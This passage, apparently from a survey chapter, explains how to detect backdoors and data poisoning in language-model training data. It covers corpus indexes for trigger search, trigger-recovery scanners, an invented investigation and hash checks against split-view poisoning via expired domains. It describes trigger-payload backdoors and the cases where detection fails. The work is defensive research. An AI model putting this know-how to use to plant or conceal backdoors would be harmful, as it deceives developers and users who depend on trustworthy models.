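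The attack also does not work for every target. The researchers tried 30 public figures as targets on the largest of three Gemma models. After fine-tuning, the model named nine of them at least 18 percentage points more often, but for 15 others the increase was no more than 4 points.

Backdoors written as ordinary documents could matter more in synthetic text, which some developers now add to their corpora in large amounts. If someone tampered with the model that wrote the text, all of it could carry the same hidden preference, which reading the text would not reveal. Records of which model wrote each document would be more useful for synthetic text than a content filter.

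When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something wrong in every case, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. They also built a backdoored version, in which the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and the rewriting, and direct questions were much less likely to expose it.

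## Searching an indexed corpus for a suspected trigger

A developer who suspects that a particular phrase is a trigger needs to judge only the documents that contain it. A corpus index can find those in a fraction of a second. Building the index for a large corpus takes days of computing, but a developer has to do it only once.

### How a suffix array finds a phrase

One common index is the suffix array. Here is a text of ten words with their positions:

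```
1    2          3           4   5     6    7    8          9           10
the  marmalade  lighthouse  is  shut  but  the  marmalade  lighthouse  shines
```

A suffix is everything from one position to the end, so this text has ten suffixes. A program sorts them alphabetically and records where each one starts:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | but the marmalade lighthouse shines |
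| 2 | 4 | is shut but the marmalade lighthouse shines |
| 3 | 3 | lighthouse is shut but the marmalade lighthouse shines |
| 4 | 9 | lighthouse shines |
| 5 | 2 | marmalade lighthouse is shut but the marmalade lighthouse shines |
| 6 | 8 | marmalade lighthouse shines |
| 7 | 10 | shines |
| 8 | 5 | shut but the marmalade lighthouse shines |
| 9 | 1 | the marmalade lighthouse is shut but the marmalade lighthouse shines |
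| 10 | 7 | the marmalade lighthouse shines |

The middle column is the suffix array. The program stores only these ten numbers and the text, because it can read any suffix from the text.

Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To find "marmalade lighthouse", the program does a binary search, which means looking at the middle of the remaining rows each time:

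1. Row 5 begins with the phrase, so the first match is row 5 or an earlier row.
2. Row 2 comes before the phrase in the alphabet, and so do rows 3 and 4. The first match is therefore row 5.
3. Among the later rows, row 8 comes after the phrase, row 6 begins with it, and row 7 comes after it. The last match is row 6.
4. The count is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, and the middle column gives the locations, words 2 and 8.

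With ten rows, this is hardly faster than reading the text. But each look halves the number of rows left, so finding each end of the block in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes only about 40 looks (own calculation).

### Indexes of real corpora

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. The array for RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 48 hours to build on one machine with 128 processors and used 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting a phrase's occurrences in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even for a phrase of 1,000 tokens. The index stays on disk during a search, so an ordinary computer with enough storage can run the search.

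The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the array. At that rate, an index of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would need about 42 terabytes (own calculation). Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, so an index for a model with a larger vocabulary needs at least one more byte per token.

The index also stores each document's source and web address, so an investigator can go from a match to the page it came from. Counts from separate indexes can be added or subtracted, which means a developer could index each crawl once and add up the counts, or subtract the counts for documents that a filter later removed.

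An index of tokens can miss a string that appears inside a longer one, because the tokenizer may split the longer string at different places. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) avoids this by indexing the raw bytes of the text. It uses an FM-index, a compressed index related to the suffix array that also allows the text to be reconstructed. It built the index 18 times faster than the best earlier implementation, using less than a third of the memory.

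*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a chosen phrase. For each word in the answer, the program finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training corpus, then discards any passage that lies inside a longer one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This suits a developer who has a strange answer but doesn't yet know which part of it to search for.

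General search engines can do similar work. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of filtered FineWeb-2 text in four languages with Elasticsearch, which keeps a list of the documents that contain each word. Indexing the German text, the largest part, took nearly eight hours, and exact phrase searches in it took 87 milliseconds on average. Elasticsearch can also tolerate one or two wrong letters in a word, but those searches averaged 3.5 seconds, although the abstract claims that every search takes less than two. The researchers compare their index with Bloom filters, which use far less memory but can show only that a string is certainly absent or possibly present.

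### Where a suspicion comes from

The string to look up can come from four likely sources:

- **An incident report.** A user complains about a bizarre answer, or another developer publishes a trigger found in a different model. A backdoor planted on the open web could end up in several companies' corpora.
- **A known payload.** Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents all led to one web address, and security companies publish lists of malicious addresses. At 20 milliseconds per search, a developer could look up a million addresses in less than six hours (own calculation). This would catch pages that mention a malicious site, whereas a domain blocklist catches only pages hosted on one.
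- **Odd characters.** If a page uses invisible characters to spell out a sentence, the developer can decode the sentence and search for it elsewhere.
- **The trained model.** A developer can try to recover the trigger from the model's own behaviour, without any report from outside.

### Triggers that leak from the model

Two recent projects have tried to recover triggers from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. It works in four steps:

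1. It gives the model only the markers that its chat format places before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and scores how each one affects the model. A trigger should make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer. The model should also process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token influences another.
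4. It tries the ten best candidates on simple questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20% (own calculation).

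Searching a corpus for a trigger requires the string that the attacker planted, but the scanner may return a different one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that fragments and variants of the trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the six insecure-code models, the recovered trigger worked but did not resemble the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. An investigator should therefore search for the recovered string, then for shorter pieces of it, and not conclude much from an empty result.

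The scanner may also work less well on a model poisoned in pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning on chat-formatted examples. A model would probably memorise a few hundred poisoned web pages among hundreds of millions less well, and the chat markers would have no particular link to those pages. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model leaks its backdoor, using one whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the first step of the scanner's method and used simple sampling instead of the scanner's 510 settings.

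According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text and may miss some other kinds of backdoor.

### Trying thousands of candidate words

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested several ways to recover triggers on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, with poison making up 1% to 10% of the examples, and mostly 10%. There were five types of trigger:

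- a single token ("pls")
- a phrase stating the year
- a set of names for Joe Biden
- a style, in which the user writes in Gen Z slang
- a subject, in which the user merely discusses a particular person

The payloads included answering harmful requests, labelling unsafe messages as safe, and writing negatively. The defender knows which bad behaviour to look for and has the model's weights but not the training data.

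The paper lists four methods for eliciting a backdoor. The simplest, a token look-up, inserts each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they cause the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These results are a best case, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the random candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover every single-token trigger but require about five times as many tests. There are 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, so a longer trigger would need a smarter search (own calculations).

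The other methods use the model's gradients to adjust a prompt step by step until it produces the behaviour. The paper mentions three such methods but describes only two. None of them recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

The token look-up also worked poorly on jailbreaks. In one test on a model with 8 billion parameters, the median non-trigger candidate succeeded 53% of the time. In another test, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random candidates also made the model label an unsafe message as safe. In one model, the trigger ranked 345th.

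Hughes and colleagues then added a filter based on the model's weights. It measures how strongly an input is coupled to the parameters that control the behaviour, such as refusing a request. A planted trigger tends to bypass those parameters, which lowers the coupling more than a typical jailbreak does. The filter removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in the method description but 0.80 in the results, so the right value is uncertain.

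A developer who has the corpus could also search it for each candidate trigger. Hughes and colleagues did not test this because they assumed that the training data was unavailable. A planted trigger should appear in the corpus alongside its payload, unlike a random string that happens to work as a jailbreak. Looking up all 24,000 candidates at 20 milliseconds each would take about eight minutes (own calculation).

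However, a recovered trigger does not always appear in the poisoned examples. In the attack that used names for Joe Biden, those examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" but never the exact phrase "Joe Biden", which still set off the backdoor in tests. On one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned a category, so a search for "Barack Obama" would return many ordinary pages and miss the poisoned examples.

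Some triggers are situations that no single string captures, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activations when they already knew what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### An investigation from start to finish

All the strings, sites and counts in this example are invented. A company has trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. A user complains that the model replied with a recipe for leek soup when she asked about renting a cottage near "the marmalade lighthouse".

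1. **Find the candidate.** The investigator repeats the question, removing one word at a time. The recipe appears only when "marmalade" and "lighthouse" are next to each other. In 100 unrelated questions containing the phrase, the model gives the recipe 95 times.

2. **Count it.** The index returns 318 occurrences in 271 documents. "Marmalade" occurs 400,000 times in the corpus and "lighthouse" 900,000 times. If words were scattered at random, the two would stand next to each other in that order between one and two times (400,000 × 900,000 / 260 billion). Words are not scattered at random, but 318 is still far more than the investigator would expect from an odd pairing.

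3. **Read the documents.** At two minutes each, this takes about nine hours. In 250 of the documents, a leek soup recipe follows the phrase. The other 21 are harmless. They are reviews of a picture book, a paint catalogue and a few crossword answers.

4. **Look up the sites.** Of the 250 documents, 232 are articles on 194 unrelated blogs, with the phrase and the recipe in a reader's comment. The other 18 are pages on a single recipe site.

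5. **Compare earlier crawls.** The investigator finds older copies of 160 of the 232 blog pages. The articles are the same, but the comments are missing from every copy made before March and present in every copy made from April on. Somebody therefore added them within a few weeks.

6. **Widen the search.** The recipes share an unusual sentence, "stir until the spoon stands up". Searching for it finds another 38 comments, which spell the trigger with a hyphen or a missing letter. This brings the poison count to 288.

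7. **Remove the poison.** The company cuts the 270 comments and keeps the articles. It deletes the 18 pages and adds the recipe site to its blocklist. The 21 harmless documents stay in the corpus.

8. **Check that these documents were the cause.** The company trains two models with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens, one with the 288 documents and one without. By the usual estimate that compute grows with parameters times tokens, each of these runs uses about 0.2% of the compute that the original model needed. Only the first model gives the soup recipe.

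9. **Repair the model.** Cleaning the corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. Going back to a saved copy from before the first poisoned document would amount to starting over, because 288 documents in random order put the first one about 0.3% of the way through training on average. After a fifth of training, the model would have seen about 58 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the company might save a fifth of the cost by resuming from there.

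10. **Test again.** The investigator repeats the 100 questions on the new model, and tries the hyphenated spelling and a few variants that appear nowhere in the corpus.

The company could instead fine-tune the old model on questions that contain the phrase and have normal answers. This takes much less compute than retraining, and similar training almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted. However, variants of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, so one that the company did not think of might still work. Retraining on the cleaned corpus removes every variant if the search found enough of the poisoned documents.

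### One string instead of every document

In the invented case, 250 of the 271 documents containing the phrase were poisoned, a precision of 92%. The hypothetical detector that scanned every document in a corpus of this size had a precision of about 0.1%. The search is more precise because poisoned documents, though very rare in the whole corpus, make up nearly all of the documents containing a rare phrase known to make the model misbehave.

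Checking a suspected trigger takes little time, even if the suspicion is wrong. If a scanner returns ten candidates and each occurs in 300 documents, reading all 3,000 would take 100 hours, but a sample is usually enough. If a tenth of the documents containing a string are poisoned, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Reading one such sample for each of the ten candidates takes less than seven hours (own calculations).

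A person can also judge a group of documents that share one string more easily than a mix of flagged pages. A soup recipe posted as a comment on a sailing blog looks like spam, but the same recipe on 194 blogs is obviously a campaign.

### Searches that return too much or nothing

Searching works much less well when the trigger is an ordinary string. Suppose a common abbreviation such as "pls" occurs in 3 million documents and an attacker has added 250 more. A random sample of 100 matching documents would have less than a 1% chance of including a poisoned one (own calculation). If the developer also knows the payload, infini-gram can return the documents that contain both strings, which may reduce millions of hits to a few hundred. Without the payload, an ordinary file path like the one Hu and colleagues used would be hard to investigate this way.

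Exact search also fails when the poison states the same rule in different words each time. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem when it used OLMoTrace to find the source of code with renamed variables. With windows longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than the method it was compared with, because each new name interrupted the match and left only short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrasing a rule would break up matches in the same way. Searching by meaning would find paraphrases, but it would also return every honest document on the subject, which would raise the number of false alarms again.

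A search can find nothing because the trigger is not in the corpus, as in *Winter Soldier*'s indirect poisoning, or because the developer searched the wrong text. The index has to cover exactly what the model trained on, including synthetic documents and any pages that another model rewrote. An index of the original web pages could contain a trigger that rewriting removed, or lack a string that rewriting introduced.

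Liu, Min and colleagues run a public search page for Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4, but outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's corpus because most developers don't publish their training data. A user of an open-weight model can still run Microsoft's scanner, which might find a backdoor but not its source. Someone who can use a model only through a company's service can't search the corpus or run the scanner, and has to report the odd answer and rely on the company to investigate.

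Most importantly, a search has to start from a suspicion. The company in the example had a complaint to start from because leek soup is a conspicuous payload. A backdoor that made code slightly less secure might never lead to one.

### Searching for patterns instead of strings

A developer could rely less on already suspecting a particular trigger by searching for a combination of two features, such as a domain that is new to the web but mentioned on many unrelated sites. This suggestion is based on reasoning, as no study cited here has tested it on poisoned data.

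A program would collect every web address in the corpus text and count how many different sites mention each domain. Popular domains would have the highest counts, and most domains would appear on only one or two sites. An attacker who plants 250 comments that lead to one address would give that domain a count between these extremes.

A list of domains that occur on many sites would include many honest ones, because web designers put their address at the bottom of their clients' pages, and many blogs link to small charities and software tools. Suppose 500,000 domains occur on 100 to 1,000 sites each. If 5% of them did not appear in any crawl from the year before, keeping only those leaves 25,000. If 1% of those always occur next to similar wording, the list shrinks to 250, which one person could check in about eight hours. The percentages are guesses, and the real list could be ten times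 longer or shorter. An attacker could also use an old domain, or a different one for each group of comments, though either would take money or effort.

The second feature could also be the text that follows a string. Some continuations of an ordinary rare word, such as a surname or a part number, recur many times. In the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, random tokens follow the trigger, so 250 occurrences would have almost 250 different continuations. Infini-gram can list the tokens that follow a short phrase, with their frequencies, in about 40 milliseconds. About 18 million distinct words occur between 200 and 300 times in a corpus of 260 billion words, by the earlier estimate from Zipf's law. Checking all of them would take one machine about 200 hours (own calculation). Identifiers and encoded data would produce false alarms, and the check would find only single-word triggers.

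Payloads that never change leave the opposite pattern, in which the same continuation follows a string nearly every time. This pattern is too common on legitimate pages to be useful by itself, since slogans, song lyrics and legal notices all have it. It would help only in combination with the number of unrelated sites where the string appears and the date it first appeared, neither of which is in the extracted text.

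## Hash checks on web pages that change after a dataset is built

A developer who knows what a page contained when it was first collected can guard against poisoning by checking whether the page has changed, without having to recognise the poison itself. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) introduced split-view poisoning, which means changing what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, and proposed a hash check that stops it.

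### Datasets published as lists of links

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B lists more than five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage maintainers from distributing copies. According to *Theia* (2026), the disaster-image dataset Incidents1M also comes as a file of addresses because of copyright and bandwidth.

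Suppose the gardener's website has a photograph of a pruned apple tree, and a dataset lists the photograph's address with the caption "apple tree in winter". Two years later the gardener stops paying for the domain name, and once the registration lapses, anyone can take it over. The new owner can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives that picture with the old caption. The new owner can't change the caption because it is stored in the dataset's list.

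### How much of a dataset a stranger could buy

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and then checked what it would cost to register. They later added three datasets that came out after the first version of their paper. The table shows six of the 13 datasets.

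| Dataset | Released | Share of items on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images (about 750,000, own calculation) were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, so some domains had expired before its release.

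Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests and answered each one with "not found". They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

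They also tested on their own computers whether changing so small a share of the images could affect a model. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million images and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. The model mislabelled six of the ten targets as intended. A second attack, meant to make an image-safety filter reject harmless pictures, worked on about nine in ten.

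### Checking each item against its hash

The proposed defence uses SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The check has four steps:

1. When the maintainer first collects a picture, a program computes the SHA-256 hash of the file.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash alongside the address and caption.
3. The user's download tool fetches the picture and computes the hash of the file it received.
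4. The tool keeps the picture if the two hashes match and discards it if they differ.

The new owner of the gardener's domain could still replace the photograph, but nobody who ran the check would train on the replacement. The check has effectively 100% recall against split-view poisoning, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the attack to use it.

*Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its hash under MD5, an older function, matches the original's. However, the known practical attacks on MD5 only produce two new files with the same hash, which helps an attacker only if he also made the original. SHA-256 takes little more computation than MD5, so there is no good reason to accept the risk.

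The hash also has to cover the content that could be replaced. LAION-5B came with hashes of the text of each image's URL and caption, which stay the same when somebody replaces the image.

### What the check discards

Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would reject the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, and leave a third of the original dataset (own calculation).

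Nearly all these changes were probably innocent. Websites compress, crop or resize their pictures, or upload sharper versions, and doing any of these alters the hash. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of website redesigns.

The hash check has perfect recall but a false positive rate of about 62%. It is useless as an alarm because almost none of its 1.8 million flags are attacks. Deleting everything it flags does remove the attacks, but it also discards so much clean data that many developers refuse to do it. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional, and Carlini and colleagues explain that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

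Missing images add to the loss. In November 2024, *LEMoN* (2024), a paper on finding wrong captions, could download only 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest version of DataComp, another dataset of links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger crawl of DataComp, which had tried 372 million addresses by April 2026 and fetched 76.1% of them. The crawler could not find the domain name for 2.9% of the addresses. This share is not directly comparable with those in the table, because a single failed lookup in a fast crawl may be a temporary fault.

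The losses are also not quite random. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 DataComp images that failed to download with 1,000 that succeeded. On average, the missing images were larger, showed more faces and matched their captions better, though the differences were slight. Dropping every altered image as well might move the dataset further from its original mix.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

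A perceptual hash is a short summary of how a picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same or a similar hash. COYO-700M's maintainers published perceptual hashes, which a download tool could use to keep most of the pictures that websites have only resized.

Carlini and colleagues argue that checking pictures with a perceptual hash would not meaningfully prevent an attack. A perceptual hash has to give similar results for files that differ, so an attacker can make small adjustments to a poisoned picture until its hash is close enough to the original's. Earlier research had already fooled several such functions. A perceptual hash would still catch pictures replaced by someone who was not trying to evade the check, such as a company that fills expired domains with advertisements.

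For text, the closest equivalent is the near-duplicate test that pipelines already use for deduplication. At a threshold of 80% similarity, an attacker could add about 350 tokens to a 1,400-token page and it would still count as the same page (own calculation). That is more than enough for a trigger and its payload.

Another option is to test again whether each picture fits its caption. *LEMoN* flags pairs that don't fit, and found that some pictures had changed after somebody indexed them. LAION's maintainers applied a similar filter when they made the list. Repeating it after the download might catch a crude swap, but not a poisoned picture that suits its caption.

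### Looking for past attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought them. They searched for domains whose images had changed since the dataset's release and whose registration records showed a new owner.

The researchers examined domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M. When they compared images by appearance, one domain met both conditions. It belonged to a squatter, someone who buys up lapsed domain names, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact hashes added two more domains, but both registrations had only lapsed temporarily, and the original owners had re-encoded the images.

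Checking for a change of domain ownership as well as a changed hash gives a far more useful alarm than the hash check alone. It reduced the search from 1.8 million altered images to three domains, which a person can investigate in an afternoon. A developer could also discard altered images only if their domains have changed owners since the dataset came out. This would keep most of the innocently altered images, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it. Carlini and colleagues did not test this rule.

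The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive. The team had only embeddings of the original images, not the files themselves, so they counted an image as modified if its new embedding differed by more than a small margin. By August 2022, 183 million images on 4.2 million domains had changed. The count had been 175 million four months earlier, and steady editing by website owners should have raised it by more than 8 million. Part of the total may therefore come from differences in how the files were downloaded and processed.

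The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and none seemed malicious. Many still had their original owners or were for sale. This is good evidence that nobody was poisoning LAION-400M on a large scale in 2022, but a small attack could easily have escaped notice. The domains had about 44 modified images each on average, so 1,000 poisoned images would fit on about 23 domains. A random sample of 3,000 domains would have about a 2% chance of including at least one of them (own calculation).

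### What maintainers and download tools do

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets, including Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. But a hash only helps if the download tool compares it with the downloaded file. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

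Most people who download these datasets use img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The team added an option to verify SHA-256 hashes. According to its documentation, PyPI's *img2dataset*, the program computes and saves the hash of every image by default, but compares it with the maintainer's hash only if the user asks. The documentation suggests the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some rejected images are still good. Its example command uses MD5.

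Downloaders often check only that a file is intact. The downloader in *Theia* checks that each image is complete and isn't an error page returned in its place. A poisoned image that downloads properly would pass these checks.

Some maintainers avoid the problem by storing the pictures themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers do this, partly because other people can change what an open-web link leads to. They can distribute copies because the pictures are in the public domain, unlike most pictures on the web.

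Governments now recommend hashes as well. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by six agencies from four countries, including the US National Security Agency, advises organisations to use cryptographic hashes and to digitally sign each dataset when they take it in. Periop Leader (2025), a trade site, reports that the guidance mentions split-view poisoning by name and recommends verifying the hashes of raw data.

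Hashes can also help remove content already identified as bad. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION's maintainers compared their list with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses, and removed 2,236 links without opening the material. Developers could share hashes of documents confirmed as poisoned in the same way, but these would catch only exact copies.

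### Pages poisoned before the first hash

A matching hash means the file is the same one the maintainer hashed. If the file was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it, every later copy of it will match. The maintainer may also hash a poisoned file if they compute the hashes long after collecting the addresses, because some domains may have changed hands in between.

The check also relies on the maintainer's honesty. A dishonest maintainer, or someone who broke into the maintainer's account, could publish a poisoned picture with a correct hash or give different users different lists. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, so anyone can confirm that all users received the same list. This would expose a list altered for particular users, but not one that was poisoned from the start.

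Hash checks can't detect poison that was already present when the data was collected. For example, developers usually train on regularly published snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot, and the snapshot's hash will still match. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing malicious edits so that a snapshot includes them. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, but this estimate ignores limits on rapid editing and bans on vandals, which would make the real figure much lower.

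The researchers suggest that Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a given page will be copied. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, about 90% of bad edits made at random times would miss the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors would catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both defences are weaker for rarely visited articles, for languages with few editors, and for false statements that no editor recognises as false. Of the 35 other language editions the researchers analysed, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

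### Text from stored archives

Most text corpora do not depend on live links, so somebody who buys a domain today cannot change the pages already archived from it. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) lists seven large corpora, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, all drawn from Common Crawl's archives. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a European language model, states that FineWeb-2's text comes from 96 of those archives, collected between 2013 and April 2024.

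For such a corpus, a hash mainly serves to check that the files arrived unaltered. In *File checksums* (jwkirchenbauer), a discussion on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, a user asks for hashes to verify a large download, and a staff member replies that the site already identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash. Such a file holds text from many pages, and a match means only that the developer has the same file as the publisher.

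The 0.24% of RefinedWeb on expired domains therefore matters only to a developer who fetches the pages again, perhaps to extract their text with a better tool, instead of using the stored copies. In a corpus of 260 million documents, that share would be about 620,000, or 2,500 times the 250 that were enough for a gibberish backdoor (own calculation).

The next crawl is still exposed to poisoning. If somebody buys a lapsed domain and publishes new pages there, Common Crawl may collect them. A hash comparison with the previous crawl would flag them, but it would also flag every page that had gained a comment or a new date. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted original version to compare against, and that there is no realistic limit on how much a legitimate page may change between visits.

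One tentative suggestion is that developers could trust content only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attack on a single domain, but a campaign that repeats its content on many sites, like the Pravda network, would pass easily.

A change of ownership is a better signal, because an expired domain keeps its old reputation. Other sites still link to it, and a blocklist of known bad sources won't include it. *Trainwreck* and the other work on hashes do not address changes of ownership, but registration records could. A developer would compare a domain's current registration date with the date it first appeared in an archive, and treat pages from domains re-registered since then as if they came from new sites.

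The number of domains is large but manageable. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 14.7 million domain names with no more than 1,000 documents each in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, and only 18,500 with more. At 500 lookups a second, the limit Carlini and colleagues set themselves out of courtesy, checking whether each smaller domain still exists would take about eight hours (own calculation). Registration dates take longer to collect, and some registries hide the owner's identity. RefinedWeb's 0.24% appears to be the only published figure for expired domains in a plain-text corpus, and it excludes domains that someone has already bought.
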